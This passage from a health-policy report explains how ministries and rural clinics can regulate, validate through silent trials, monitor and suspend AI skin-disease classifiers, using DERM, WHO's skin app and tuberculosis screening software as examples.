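The US state of Utah is reducing supervision differently, in stages. Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026) describes a pilot that began in October, in which an AI from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatment without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of creams and other skin treatments. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then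 checks a weekly sample.

The stages make sense for acne, which is common and rarely dangerous. If the doctor finds no serious errors in 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. If there are none in 500 patients, that upper limit falls to 0.6%. The short list of treatments also limits the harm a mistake can cause.

A clinic that used the same numbers for leprosy would learn almost nothing about whether the program can detect it. If 0.2% of the clinic's patients have leprosy, the first 500 would include about one case, and the program could pass every stage without ever recognising the disease. A ministry should instead tie each stage to the number of confirmed cases of each dangerous disease. To be reasonably sure that a program's sensitivity for leprosy is at least 95%, a ministry would need to see it identify 59 consecutive cases correctly, and many clinics would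 have to pool their cases to reach that number.

### Safeguards a district clinic could copy

Most of the English and American safeguards cost little in themselves, but several assume that a specialist or a laboratory is available.

| Safeguard | What it requires | Use in a district clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the program and ask for consent | A short form, read aloud if necessary | Can copy now |
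| Retake poor photographs | Practice and decent light | Can copy now |
| Tell patients when to come back | A few minutes | Can copy now |
| List the patients the program must not assess | Somewhere to send them | Needs a referral route or teledermatology |
| Have every case checked at first | A dermatologist, who can be far away | Possible for a limited period |
| Compare answers with biopsies | A pathology laboratory | Needs a regional hospital |
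| Find cleared patients who later turn out to be ill | Linked medical records | Can telephone or visit a sample |

Advice on when to return probably gives the most benefit for the effort. In England, patients whom DERM discharges get written advice to watch the growth and seek help if it changes. In a rural clinic, limiting how long each diagnosis stands serves the same purpose.

An exclusion list does more harm than good if excluded patients go home without further care. A rural list could name cases that must always go to a remote dermatologist, such as a dark spot on the sole or under a nail, a numb patch, or a wound that won't heal. That might be only a few patients a month, which a small teledermatology service could handle.

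Before it adopted DERM, the English system already had staff to photograph patients, dermatologists, and laboratories that confirm most cancers. Its results therefore apply to the whole system rather than to DERM alone. DERM costs £30 per referral, which makes it one of the cheaper parts.

### When an app is a medical device

Whether the law treats a product as a medical device usually depends on its intended purpose, meaning what the maker says it is for. A picture atlas that teaches nurses what leprosy looks like is a training aid and needs no approval in most countries. A program that lists likely diseases from a photograph of a particular patient will normally count as a medical device, because it supplies information for that patient's diagnosis.

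A product's stated purpose also limits what its approval covers. NICE left a second program, Moleanalyzer pro, out of its assessment because the maker intends it to help doctors decide whether to biopsy pigmented growths, not to sort referrals. DERM is intended for adults with suspected skin cancer, so using it on a child with a rash would fall outside its approval, even if the program gave an answer.

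Some makers have tried to stay outside device law with a disclaimer. The apps in the early melanoma test carried notices saying they were for educational purposes, but the investigators warned that people could still be harmed by relying on them. WHO's Skin NTDs app raises a similar question because the Kenyan workers used it for diagnosis, although it was meant to build their skills. Its reference pages look like a training aid, but its classifiers do what a diagnostic device does, so a national regulator could reasonably treat them as one whatever the app's description says.

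Once a product counts as a medical device, its risk class determines how closely it is scrutinised. Physics World noted that in 2020 Europe put skin cancer apps in class 1, alongside plasters and reading glasses, and that no such app had approval in the United States. DERM now has a class III certificate, the highest European class. Because a European CE mark can reflect very different levels of scrutiny, a buyer should ask for the class and the exact purpose on the certificate.

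Countries with few dermatologists also have medical device laws. India has counted software intended for diagnosis as a medical device since April 2020 and sorts devices into four risk classes. Brazil's regulator, Anvisa, adopted a resolution on medical software in 2022. South Africa's legal definition of a device includes software, and companies that make, import or distribute devices need a licence from the regulator, SAHPRA. In Kenya, the Pharmacy and Poisons Board oversees medical devices. These rules are general, and how they apply to a free app on a nurse's own phone can be unclear. A ministry should ask its regulator for a written decision on the particular program and use before it trains anyone to use it.

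WHO's guidance on AI for health has no legal force, but ministries can write it into contracts. The 2021 ethics guidance sets out broad principles, including safety, transparency, fairness and clear responsibility. In its more practical 2023 advice for regulators, WHO asks developers to state the intended use, test the program on data from outside the training set and keep monitoring it after release. WHO has not yet publicly shown that its own skin app fully meets that standard, since results from the app's Kenyan field test have appeared only in short abstracts that don't report results for each disease.

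### Who answers for a wrong diagnosis

In England, NICE's guidance leaves health professionals responsible for decisions about their own patients. This rule is clear enough when a dermatologist reviews DERM's result, but when DERM clears a patient and no professional looks at the picture, it is much harder to say who made the decision. The hospital chose to use the program, the company built it and the general practitioner made the referral.

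Suppose a rural nurse uses an app that lists only harmless diseases for a patient with leprosy, and sends the patient home with a cream. If the maker has labelled the app a training aid, it can argue that the nurse misused it. The blame would then fall on the person with the least training and the least money, even though the ministry may have told the nurse to use the app.

A ministry can prevent some of this by deciding beforehand who will compensate an injured patient and writing the maker's share into the contract. WHO's 2021 guidance raises the possibility of a fund that pays injured patients without requiring them to prove fault. Such a fund would suit places where few patients could afford a lawyer, though it would still need financing.

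Any such arrangement needs a record to work. The clinic should keep the photograph, the program's version, the list it displayed, and the nurse's own diagnosis before and after seeing that list. Without these, nobody can tell whether the program misled the nurse or the nurse overruled a correct suggestion. The record would also protect a careful nurse and help with monitoring the tool. England also has a national scheme, the Yellow Card, to which anyone can report harm from a medical device. A country without an equivalent could start with a telephone number for such reports.

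### Consent and who owns the photographs

NHS England has written a template consent form and leaflets for DERM. NICE's committee thought patients should be told how the program compares with a dermatologist and how long each route takes, so that they can decline. A patient in England who declines gets a human assessment. In a village clinic, the alternative may be a nurse's unaided guess. The nurse should tell patients that they can refuse the photograph and still be treated.

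A single signature on a consent form often covers several different uses of a photograph. A patient may be happy for the program to analyse it, or for a dermatologist to see it, but not for a company to train new software on it or for researchers to publish it. Separate questions for treatment, training and publication would take perhaps another minute. The patient should also know that a clinic can delete a stored photograph, but can't easily remove what a network has already learned from it or recall copies of a public dataset.

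A face, a tattoo or, in a small village, an unusual disease can identify a patient. The Senegalese study leaves out faces and fingers, which protects patients, but a program trained only on such pictures may do badly on those parts of the body. Where stigma is severe, as with leprosy, a patient could lose a job or a marriage because of a leak. Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 treats health information as sensitive personal data, which gives patients some legal protection, but this is hard to enforce when staff keep patients' pictures on their own phones or send them through a chat group.

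Copyright in a photograph usually belongs to whoever took it or to their employer. The patient has rights over personal information in it, and a dataset's licence may set further terms. None of these gives the village or country where the pictures were taken a share in a product built from them.

The pictures have commercial value, and DERM's price list gives a rare hint of it. An assessment with a review by hospital staff costs £38.20, or £35.90 if the hospital shares its later biopsy results with Skin Analytics. The company is in effect paying £2.30 per referral for the confirmed diagnoses, or £23,000 for 10,000 referrals. Photographs of leprosy or mycetoma on dark skin are far scarcer than photographs of English moles, so a developer might reasonably pay more for them.

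Public datasets, such as the 5,623 West African photographs that Wang and colleagues released, let any researcher, in Africa or elsewhere, test a program. They also let a company train a product for free and sell it to the clinics that took the pictures. Keeping every picture private would prevent that, but it would also reduce outside testing, and patients would be worse off if more programs went into use untested. A ministry can get most of what it needs through the agreement it signs before collection starts. The ministry could keep a full copy of the photographs, require free or cheap use of any program trained on them, and withhold some pictures from developers so that it can test every new version itself.

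## How to test and monitor a tool locally

Other medical AI programs, like skin classifiers, are less accurate outside the place where they were developed. *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* (Chen, Li and Lin, 2026) pooled 171 studies of AI that regulators had approved or hospitals were already using. Most of the programs analysed scans or other medical images. Among patients from the country or city where the program was developed, the programs were right in 82.9% of cases and clinicians in 77.3%. Among patients from elsewhere, the programs were right in 74.1% and clinicians in 76.3%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

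The two groups contain different studies, so moving a program may not have caused the whole nine-point drop. None of the studies came from a low-income country. About eight came from lower-middle-income countries, where the programs scored 76.7% and clinicians 82.2%, a difference that could also be due to chance. Chen and colleagues argue that a program that only equals a competent clinician can still help where clinicians are scarce. But they warn that equalling overworked staff with poor equipment is a low bar, and want every program tested locally against an objective standard before use.

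### Write down the use first

Local validation means testing a tool with the patients, phones and staff of the place where it will be used. It starts with a written statement of that use. For example, nurses at 12 dispensaries, who have each taken a three-day course in skin disease, will use version 3.2 of a program on anyone with a skin complaint to decide whether to treat, test for loss of feeling or refer. The version number matters because an update can change the program's answers.

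The statement should also define what counts as a correct answer and set a pass mark for each dangerous disease. The Kenyan abstracts do not make clear whether the right disease had to come first on the app's list or could appear anywhere on it. A team that chooses a definition after seeing the results will be tempted to pick the one that makes the tool look more accurate.

### Enrol every patient and count every failure

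The team then tries to enrol everyone who comes with a skin complaint during the test, and lists those who refuse or whom staff miss. This stops health workers from choosing which patients to photograph, as they may have done in Kenya. The clinic's usual staff should take the photographs in the usual room, with their own phones and connection, and without the free mobile data that the Kenyan project supplied.

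If the upload fails or the program rejects the photograph, staff should get as many attempts as they would have on a working day. If none produces an answer, the team should count the case as a failure, for the same reason that applies to the leprosy photographs WHO's classifier could not process.

### Set the reference diagnosis

A photograph can't settle every diagnosis, so the reference has to depend on the disease:

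| Suspected disease | Reference diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Eczema, impetigo, scabies | A dermatologist's examination |
| Ringworm | A skin scraping under the microscope |
| Leprosy | An examination of feeling and nerves, with a skin smear or biopsy |
| Buruli ulcer, cutaneous leishmaniasis | A laboratory test on a sample from the sore |
| Yaws | A blood test |
| Skin cancer | A biopsy |

*Checklist for Evaluation of Image-Based Artificial Intelligence Reports in Dermatology* (Daneshjou, Barata and colleagues, 2021) also recommends biopsy for cancers, though it notes that pathologists often disagree about some, including melanoma.

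Whoever makes the reference diagnosis must not see the program's answer, which could sway them. If a dermatologist can visit only occasionally, a remote dermatologist can diagnose the remaining patients from photographs, but the team should report those results separately. Some patients will have no agreed diagnosis. The team can calculate accuracy twice, counting the program as right about all of these patients and then as wrong about all of them, to show how much they could change the result.

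### Run the program silently

In a silent trial, the program analyses real patients' photographs, but the people treating those patients can't see its answers. The nurse photographs the patient, records a diagnosis and treats the patient as usual, while the screen shows only that the photograph has arrived. A dermatologist makes the reference diagnosis within a few days, and the clinic calls back anyone who needs different treatment, so those patients benefit from the trial even if the program is useless.

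*The silent trial* describes a silent trial of a program that predicts which infants with a swollen kidney have a blockage. The program's AUROC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 in the trial, which is no better than guessing. The investigators found that the new patients differed in age and in which kidney was affected, and that the image format had changed. After they corrected for these differences, the AUROC was 0.85 to 0.91 on two further sets of patients. Doctors had not seen the faulty version's predictions, so its errors could not have affected any infant's treatment.

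A silent trial also measures how accurate the nurses are without help, which most field tests of skin apps have not reported. If, among 600 patients, the nurse and the program are both right for 260, only the program is right for 190 and only the nurse is right for 60, the program's advice could correct at most 190 of the nurses' diagnoses and make at most 60 correct ones wrong. The actual numbers depend on when nurses follow the advice, which can be measured only in live use.

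There is no standard way to run such a trial. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, cites work that found no formal guidance and widely varying terminology. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in context*, call the lack of local evidence on performance, equity and safety a major gap. Approval may be fairly simple if the trial does not change patients' care. A British hospital's governance team approved a silent run of chest X-ray software as a service evaluation, according to *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*. Those patients were having X-rays anyway, but a skin clinic would be taking photographs specially for the trial, so it should ask for consent.

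### Choose the cut-offs

Tuberculosis programmes have more experience of setting thresholds. They use software to score chest X-rays and give a laboratory test to anyone whose score is above the threshold. The Stop TB Partnership warns that no single threshold suits every product, version and use, and that a score of 30 from one product does not mean the same as 30 from another. WHO's *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters* (2021) comes with an online tool for choosing a threshold. A programme enters its patients' scores and laboratory results, and the tool calculates the missed cases, false alarms and testing costs at each threshold.

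A skin clinic can make the same table from its silent trial. These invented results are for leprosy:

| Score needed for a flag | Leprosy patients flagged, of 50 | Other patients flagged, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 | 5 |
| 20% | 40 | 30 |
| 5% | 46 | 150 |

At 15 skin patients a day, the lowest cut-off produces about two false alarms a day, which is acceptable if a flag leads only to a quick test for loss of feeling. To decide which patients to refer, the team can use the threshold worked out earlier. The team should choose cut-offs using half the patients and check them on the other half, because a cut-off usually performs better on the group it was chosen to fit than on later patients.

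### Look behind the average

The team should report results separately for each important disease and by skin tone, age and type of phone, so it has to record these details at the visit. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology*, the company's account of DERM at two hospital trusts, reports that staff in Birmingham had not recorded skin type for 63% of the growths that the first version assessed. As a result, nobody could check the results for those growths by skin type.

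Small groups produce misleading differences. A team that makes 20 unrelated comparisons has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference by luck, so it should choose the few that matter most in advance. Phones are easier to compare than patients because staff can photograph the same 50 people with a cheap phone and a good one. Any difference in the tool's answers must come from the photographs.

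### How many patients

The number of patients depends on how precise the answer has to be. To estimate a sensitivity $p$ to within a margin $d$ either way, with 95% confidence, a test needs about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \, p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

patients who have the disease. For a sensitivity of 90% and a margin of 5 percentage points, this gives 139. Because the test enrols everyone with a skin complaint, the total depends on how common the disease is:

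| Share of skin patients with the disease | Total for a margin of 5 points | Total for a margin of 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 695 | 175 |
| 2% | 6,950 | 1,750 |
| 0.2% | 69,500 | 17,500 |

A clinic with 15 skin patients a day would need about nine weeks for the 695, almost two years for the 6,950 and more than 18 years for the 69,500. (The formula is only approximate for the wider margin, which rests on about 35 patients with the disease.)

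By the $3/n$ rule given earlier, a program that misses none of 30 leprosy patients could still have a true miss rate of about 10%. Rejecting a bad program takes far fewer patients. A program with 90% sensitivity would miss four or more of ten leprosy patients only about 1% of the time, so a clinic that sees this many misses can stop the test and decide not to buy the program.

### What small clinics can do

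**Pool sites.** Several clinics can follow one protocol and combine their patients. Patients at the same clinic share a nurse, a phone and a room, so each adds less information than a patient from a new clinic would. If each clinic contributes $m$ patients with the disease, the total must grow by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where $\rho$ measures how alike results are within a clinic, from 0 for no more than chance to 1 for identical. With a $\rho$ of 0.05 and 14 patients per clinic, the 139 become about 230, from 17 clinics. With five per clinic, 167 patients from 34 clinics are enough. Many clinics with a few patients each are therefore better than a few large ones, if the team can manage them all.

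**Adding patients with rare diseases.** A clinic that can't wait for leprosy patients to arrive can send its own staff and phones to a treatment centre to photograph newly diagnosed patients. WHO allows a similar design for tuberculosis, with separate groups of people who do and don't have the disease. The group without leprosy should include people with diseases that look like it, or the test will be too easy.

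Adding leprosy patients to a test inflates the positive predictive value, which is the share of the program's flags that are right. If the program flags 45 of 50 leprosy patients and ten of 50 others, that share is 82%. In a clinic where 0.2% of patients have leprosy, it would be less than 1% with the same sensitivity and specificity. Patients from a treatment centre may also have more obvious disease than those a nurse overlooks, so the measured sensitivity is probably too high.

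**Borrowing evidence.** A clinic can use results from elsewhere if it states how much weight it gives them. Suppose a tool detected 85 of 100 leprosy patients in a neighbouring country's test and 15 of 20 in the local test. The local figure alone is 75%, with a very wide margin of error. Pooling the two tests gives 83%, but assumes that the places are alike. Counting each foreign patient as a fifth of a local one gives 80%. The team should publish all three figures, and test more patients if its decision depends on which figure it uses. If the tool had detected only 12 of 20 local patients, borrowing would be a mistake, because a tool with 85% sensitivity would detect 12 or fewer less than 1% of the time.

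Old village skin surveys could be used to set a tool's thresholds for screening the general population, if the investigators kept photographs and examined everyone. *Computer-aided detection thresholds for digital chest radiography interpretation in tuberculosis diagnostic algorithms* (Vanobberghen, Keter and Jacobs, 2024) proposes doing this with existing tuberculosis surveys.

### Begin with supervised use

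Once the program passes its silent trial, nurses can start to see its answers. They should record their own diagnosis first, and a remote dermatologist should check every case within a few days. The clinic can then find cases where a nurse changed a correct diagnosis to a wrong one after seeing the program's answer, while there is still time to correct the mistake. This supervision should last until the dermatologist has seen enough confirmed cases of each dangerous disease.

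The test evaluates how nurses use the program as much as the program itself. Investigators should record how long each consultation takes, when and why nurses reject a suggestion, and whether nurses improve or grow careless with practice. Investigators can also fix the screen or the instructions between rounds, provided they note which version the nurse used for each patient.

### Keep checking after launch

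Problems with AI devices often appear early. Of 950 that the US regulator had authorised by November 2024, 60 were later recalled, and 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, according to the 2026 commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*.

A remote dermatologist can't review every patient indefinitely, so a clinic will need to review a sample. One arrangement in WHO's tuberculosis toolkit has a person reread every abnormal X-ray and 10% of the normal ones. When only some of the normal results are reviewed, the clinic has to scale up the number of missed cases to estimate the total. Suppose a skin program flags scabies in 200 of 1,000 patients and the dermatologist confirms 140 of them. The dermatologist then reviews a random 80 of the other 800 patients and finds two with scabies, which suggests about 20 in all. The estimated sensitivity is 140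 of 160, or 88%. Without scaling up, the clinic would report 140 of 142, or 99%.

Because the estimate rests on only two cases, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 67% to 98%. Reviewing 400 of the cleared patients and finding ten cases would give the same 88% estimate but narrow the range to roughly 80–94%. A fixed 10% sample is therefore too small for most single clinics, but a district could get a useful estimate by combining several months of reviews.

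A clinic can monitor some warning signs without a dermatologist. WHO advises tuberculosis programmes to track the share of images that the software calls abnormal. Similarly, a skin clinic can count each month how often the program suggests each disease, how often it gives no answer and how often its answer differs from the nurse's. If the program starts suggesting ringworm twice as often, the cause may be an outbreak, a new phone or a change to the program, and the clinic should find out which. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* adds late diagnoses, staff training and use outside the approved purpose to the things to monitor.

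A fall in referrals may mean that local treatment has improved or that the tool is giving false reassurance. To check, staff can telephone 20 randomly chosen patients they treated locally each month and ask whether their skin has healed.

Some missed cancers are found when patients return. DERM's monitoring team counted a cancer as missed if a discharged patient came back with it within six months. Three dermatologists and an AI expert then looked for the cause. Two missed melanomas lay under the skin with no change on the surface, and the panel decided that the program should never have been used on them. Better rules on whom to photograph might have prevented those two errors, but a better classifier would not have.

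Six months of follow-up is much too short for leprosy, which patients often have for a year or more before diagnosis. Instead, a district can check, for each new patient on its leprosy register, whether a clinic photographed that person earlier and what the program suggested. This takes a few minutes per patient and finds the misses that matter most, including those in patients later diagnosed at another clinic in the district.

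### Retest after every update

DERM's company replaced the program with a new version partway through the study. The table shows how the two versions did in Birmingham:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless growths cleared | 49.4% | 73.4% |
| Cancers labelled as cancer | 96.0% | 98.9% |
| Cancers, precancers and similar growths referred | 93.4% | 87.4% |

The new version cleared many more harmless growths and did at least as well on cancers, but it referred a smaller share of all the growths that needed attention. The same happened at the other trust, where that share fell from 94.9% to 89.5%. The two versions were used on different patients, which may explain part of the change. Still, a hospital that tracked only cancers would have missed the drop.

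A clinic can compare the old and new versions of a tool more fairly by running both on a few hundred diagnosed photographs that it has kept and the developer has never seen. If the new version corrects 40 of the old version's errors but gets 15 cases wrong that the old version got right, someone should review those 15 before the clinic installs it. The contract should let the clinic keep the old version until that review is done.

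### Decide in advance when to stop

There is little evidence on how health services withdraw a program in practice, as *Clinical AI Beyond Development* notes. Staff who have come to rely on an app may also be slow to give it up, so the rules should exist before launch. A ministry could start from these:

| Event | Action |
|---|---|
| The program changes without notice | Stop using it until the new version passes a retest |
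| It misses five or more of 20 confirmed cases of a dangerous disease | Suspend it at every clinic that uses it |
| A miss leads to death or disability | Review the case within a week, and suspend if the error could recur |
| The share of photographs with no answer doubles | Check phones and connections, and suspend if the fault lasts a month |
| The dermatologist's reviews stop | Suspend after a month |

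If the tool's sensitivity is still 90%, the rule on misses will trigger a needless suspension in about 4% of 20-case blocks. If sensitivity has fallen to 70%, the rule will detect the drop in about 76% of blocks. Clinics would have to pool their leprosy cases to fill a block within a reasonable time.

Each rule for suspending the program needs a named person who can order the suspension without the maker's agreement. Staff also need something to use instead, such as a paper guide and a teledermatology number. After a suspension for missed cases, the clinic should trace the patients the program cleared since its last satisfactory check.

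### What to report

Three reporting standards, which cover different stages, help outsiders judge such a test. A ministry can ask a company for the completed checklists before buying its tool.

STARD-AI (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2025) is a reporting guideline for studies of diagnostic accuracy, including silent trials. Investigators must report who the users are, whether patients were consecutive, which devices took the images, and whether they fixed the cut-offs in advance. They must also explain how they chose the sample size, handled missing and unclear results, and checked for bias, and include a table of the program's answers against the reference diagnoses. The Kenyan abstracts lack this table, which makes them much harder to interpret.

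DECIDE-AI is a guideline for reporting studies of an AI program's first small-scale use on live patients. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022), in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, consulted 151 experts to produce 17 items specific to AI and ten general ones. Researchers are expected to report the program's version, its intended users and its place in the patient's care, with a focus on safety and how people work with the program. A comparison group is optional because such studies are usually too small to show whether patients do better.

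CLEAR Derm, the checklist by Daneshjou and colleagues, has 25 items for programs that analyse skin images. They cover cameras, lighting, pen marks and how the investigators judged skin tone. They also cover how the program behaves when a patient's disease was not in its training data. This is what a rural clinic most needs to know about a classifier that recognises only a few diseases.

A study with a completed reporting checklist can still be poor. Vasey and colleagues say that their standard covers how to report research, not how to do it, and an investigator can satisfy many items by admitting that nobody did the work. In one study's copy of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, for software that analyses sound, the spaces for sample size, bias checks and harm from the test are blank. A buyer can ask about such gaps.

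### Whether poor health systems can afford this

A ministry may reasonably object that it can't pay for all this testing, and that patients will go without help in the meantime. No published study appears to give the cost of validating a skin classifier in a poor country, but the scarcest resource is probably the dermatologist's time. At five minutes a patient, 695 patients take about 58 hours. The 6,950 patients needed for a disease that affects 2% of patients take about 580 hours, or more than 14 working weeks. In a country with ten dermatologists, that would noticeably reduce the care available to other patients.

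The cost of delay depends on how likely the program is to do harm. Assume that a good program would find ten extra leprosy patients a year in a district, that a bad one would lose ten, and that nobody would notice a bad one for five years. Six months of testing costs five patients if the program is good and saves 50 if it is bad. Testing is then worth the delay if the chance of a bad program is above 5 in 55, or about 9%. Given how often skin programs have done much worse in outside tests, few ministries could be confident of a risk below that. (The sum assumes that the test gives the right verdict. A weaker test would need a higher risk to justify the same delay.)

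Testing can also take fewer resources. The Stop TB Partnership lists four ways to choose a threshold for TB detection software, from "set and forget" to a full WHO study, with two kinds of gradual adjustment in between. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler method developed within a screening project in Manila. A skin clinic could similarly shorten its silent trial and move early to supervised use, where patients already benefit and the dermatologist's checks supply the data. This is riskier for leprosy than for scabies, and it is safe only if the dermatologist actually does the checks.

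Countries would save the most by sharing a test set. If 15 countries in a region built one with 139 patients for each of 20 diseases, they would need 2,780 patients, or about 185 per country. An independent body could test every new program and update on the photographs and publish the results for each disease. It would have to keep the photographs secret, because developers might otherwise train on them. A public collection such as SkincAIr's is valuable for training but can't also serve as the test set.

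A regional set would not show how well a program works with one district's phones, staff and mix of diseases, so each country would still need a local trial. But the regional set would supply the figures for rare diseases, so the local trial could concentrate on failed photographs, false alarms and common conditions. The 695 patients needed for a disease that 20% of patients have would be enough for much of this, and a busy clinic sees that many in about nine weeks.
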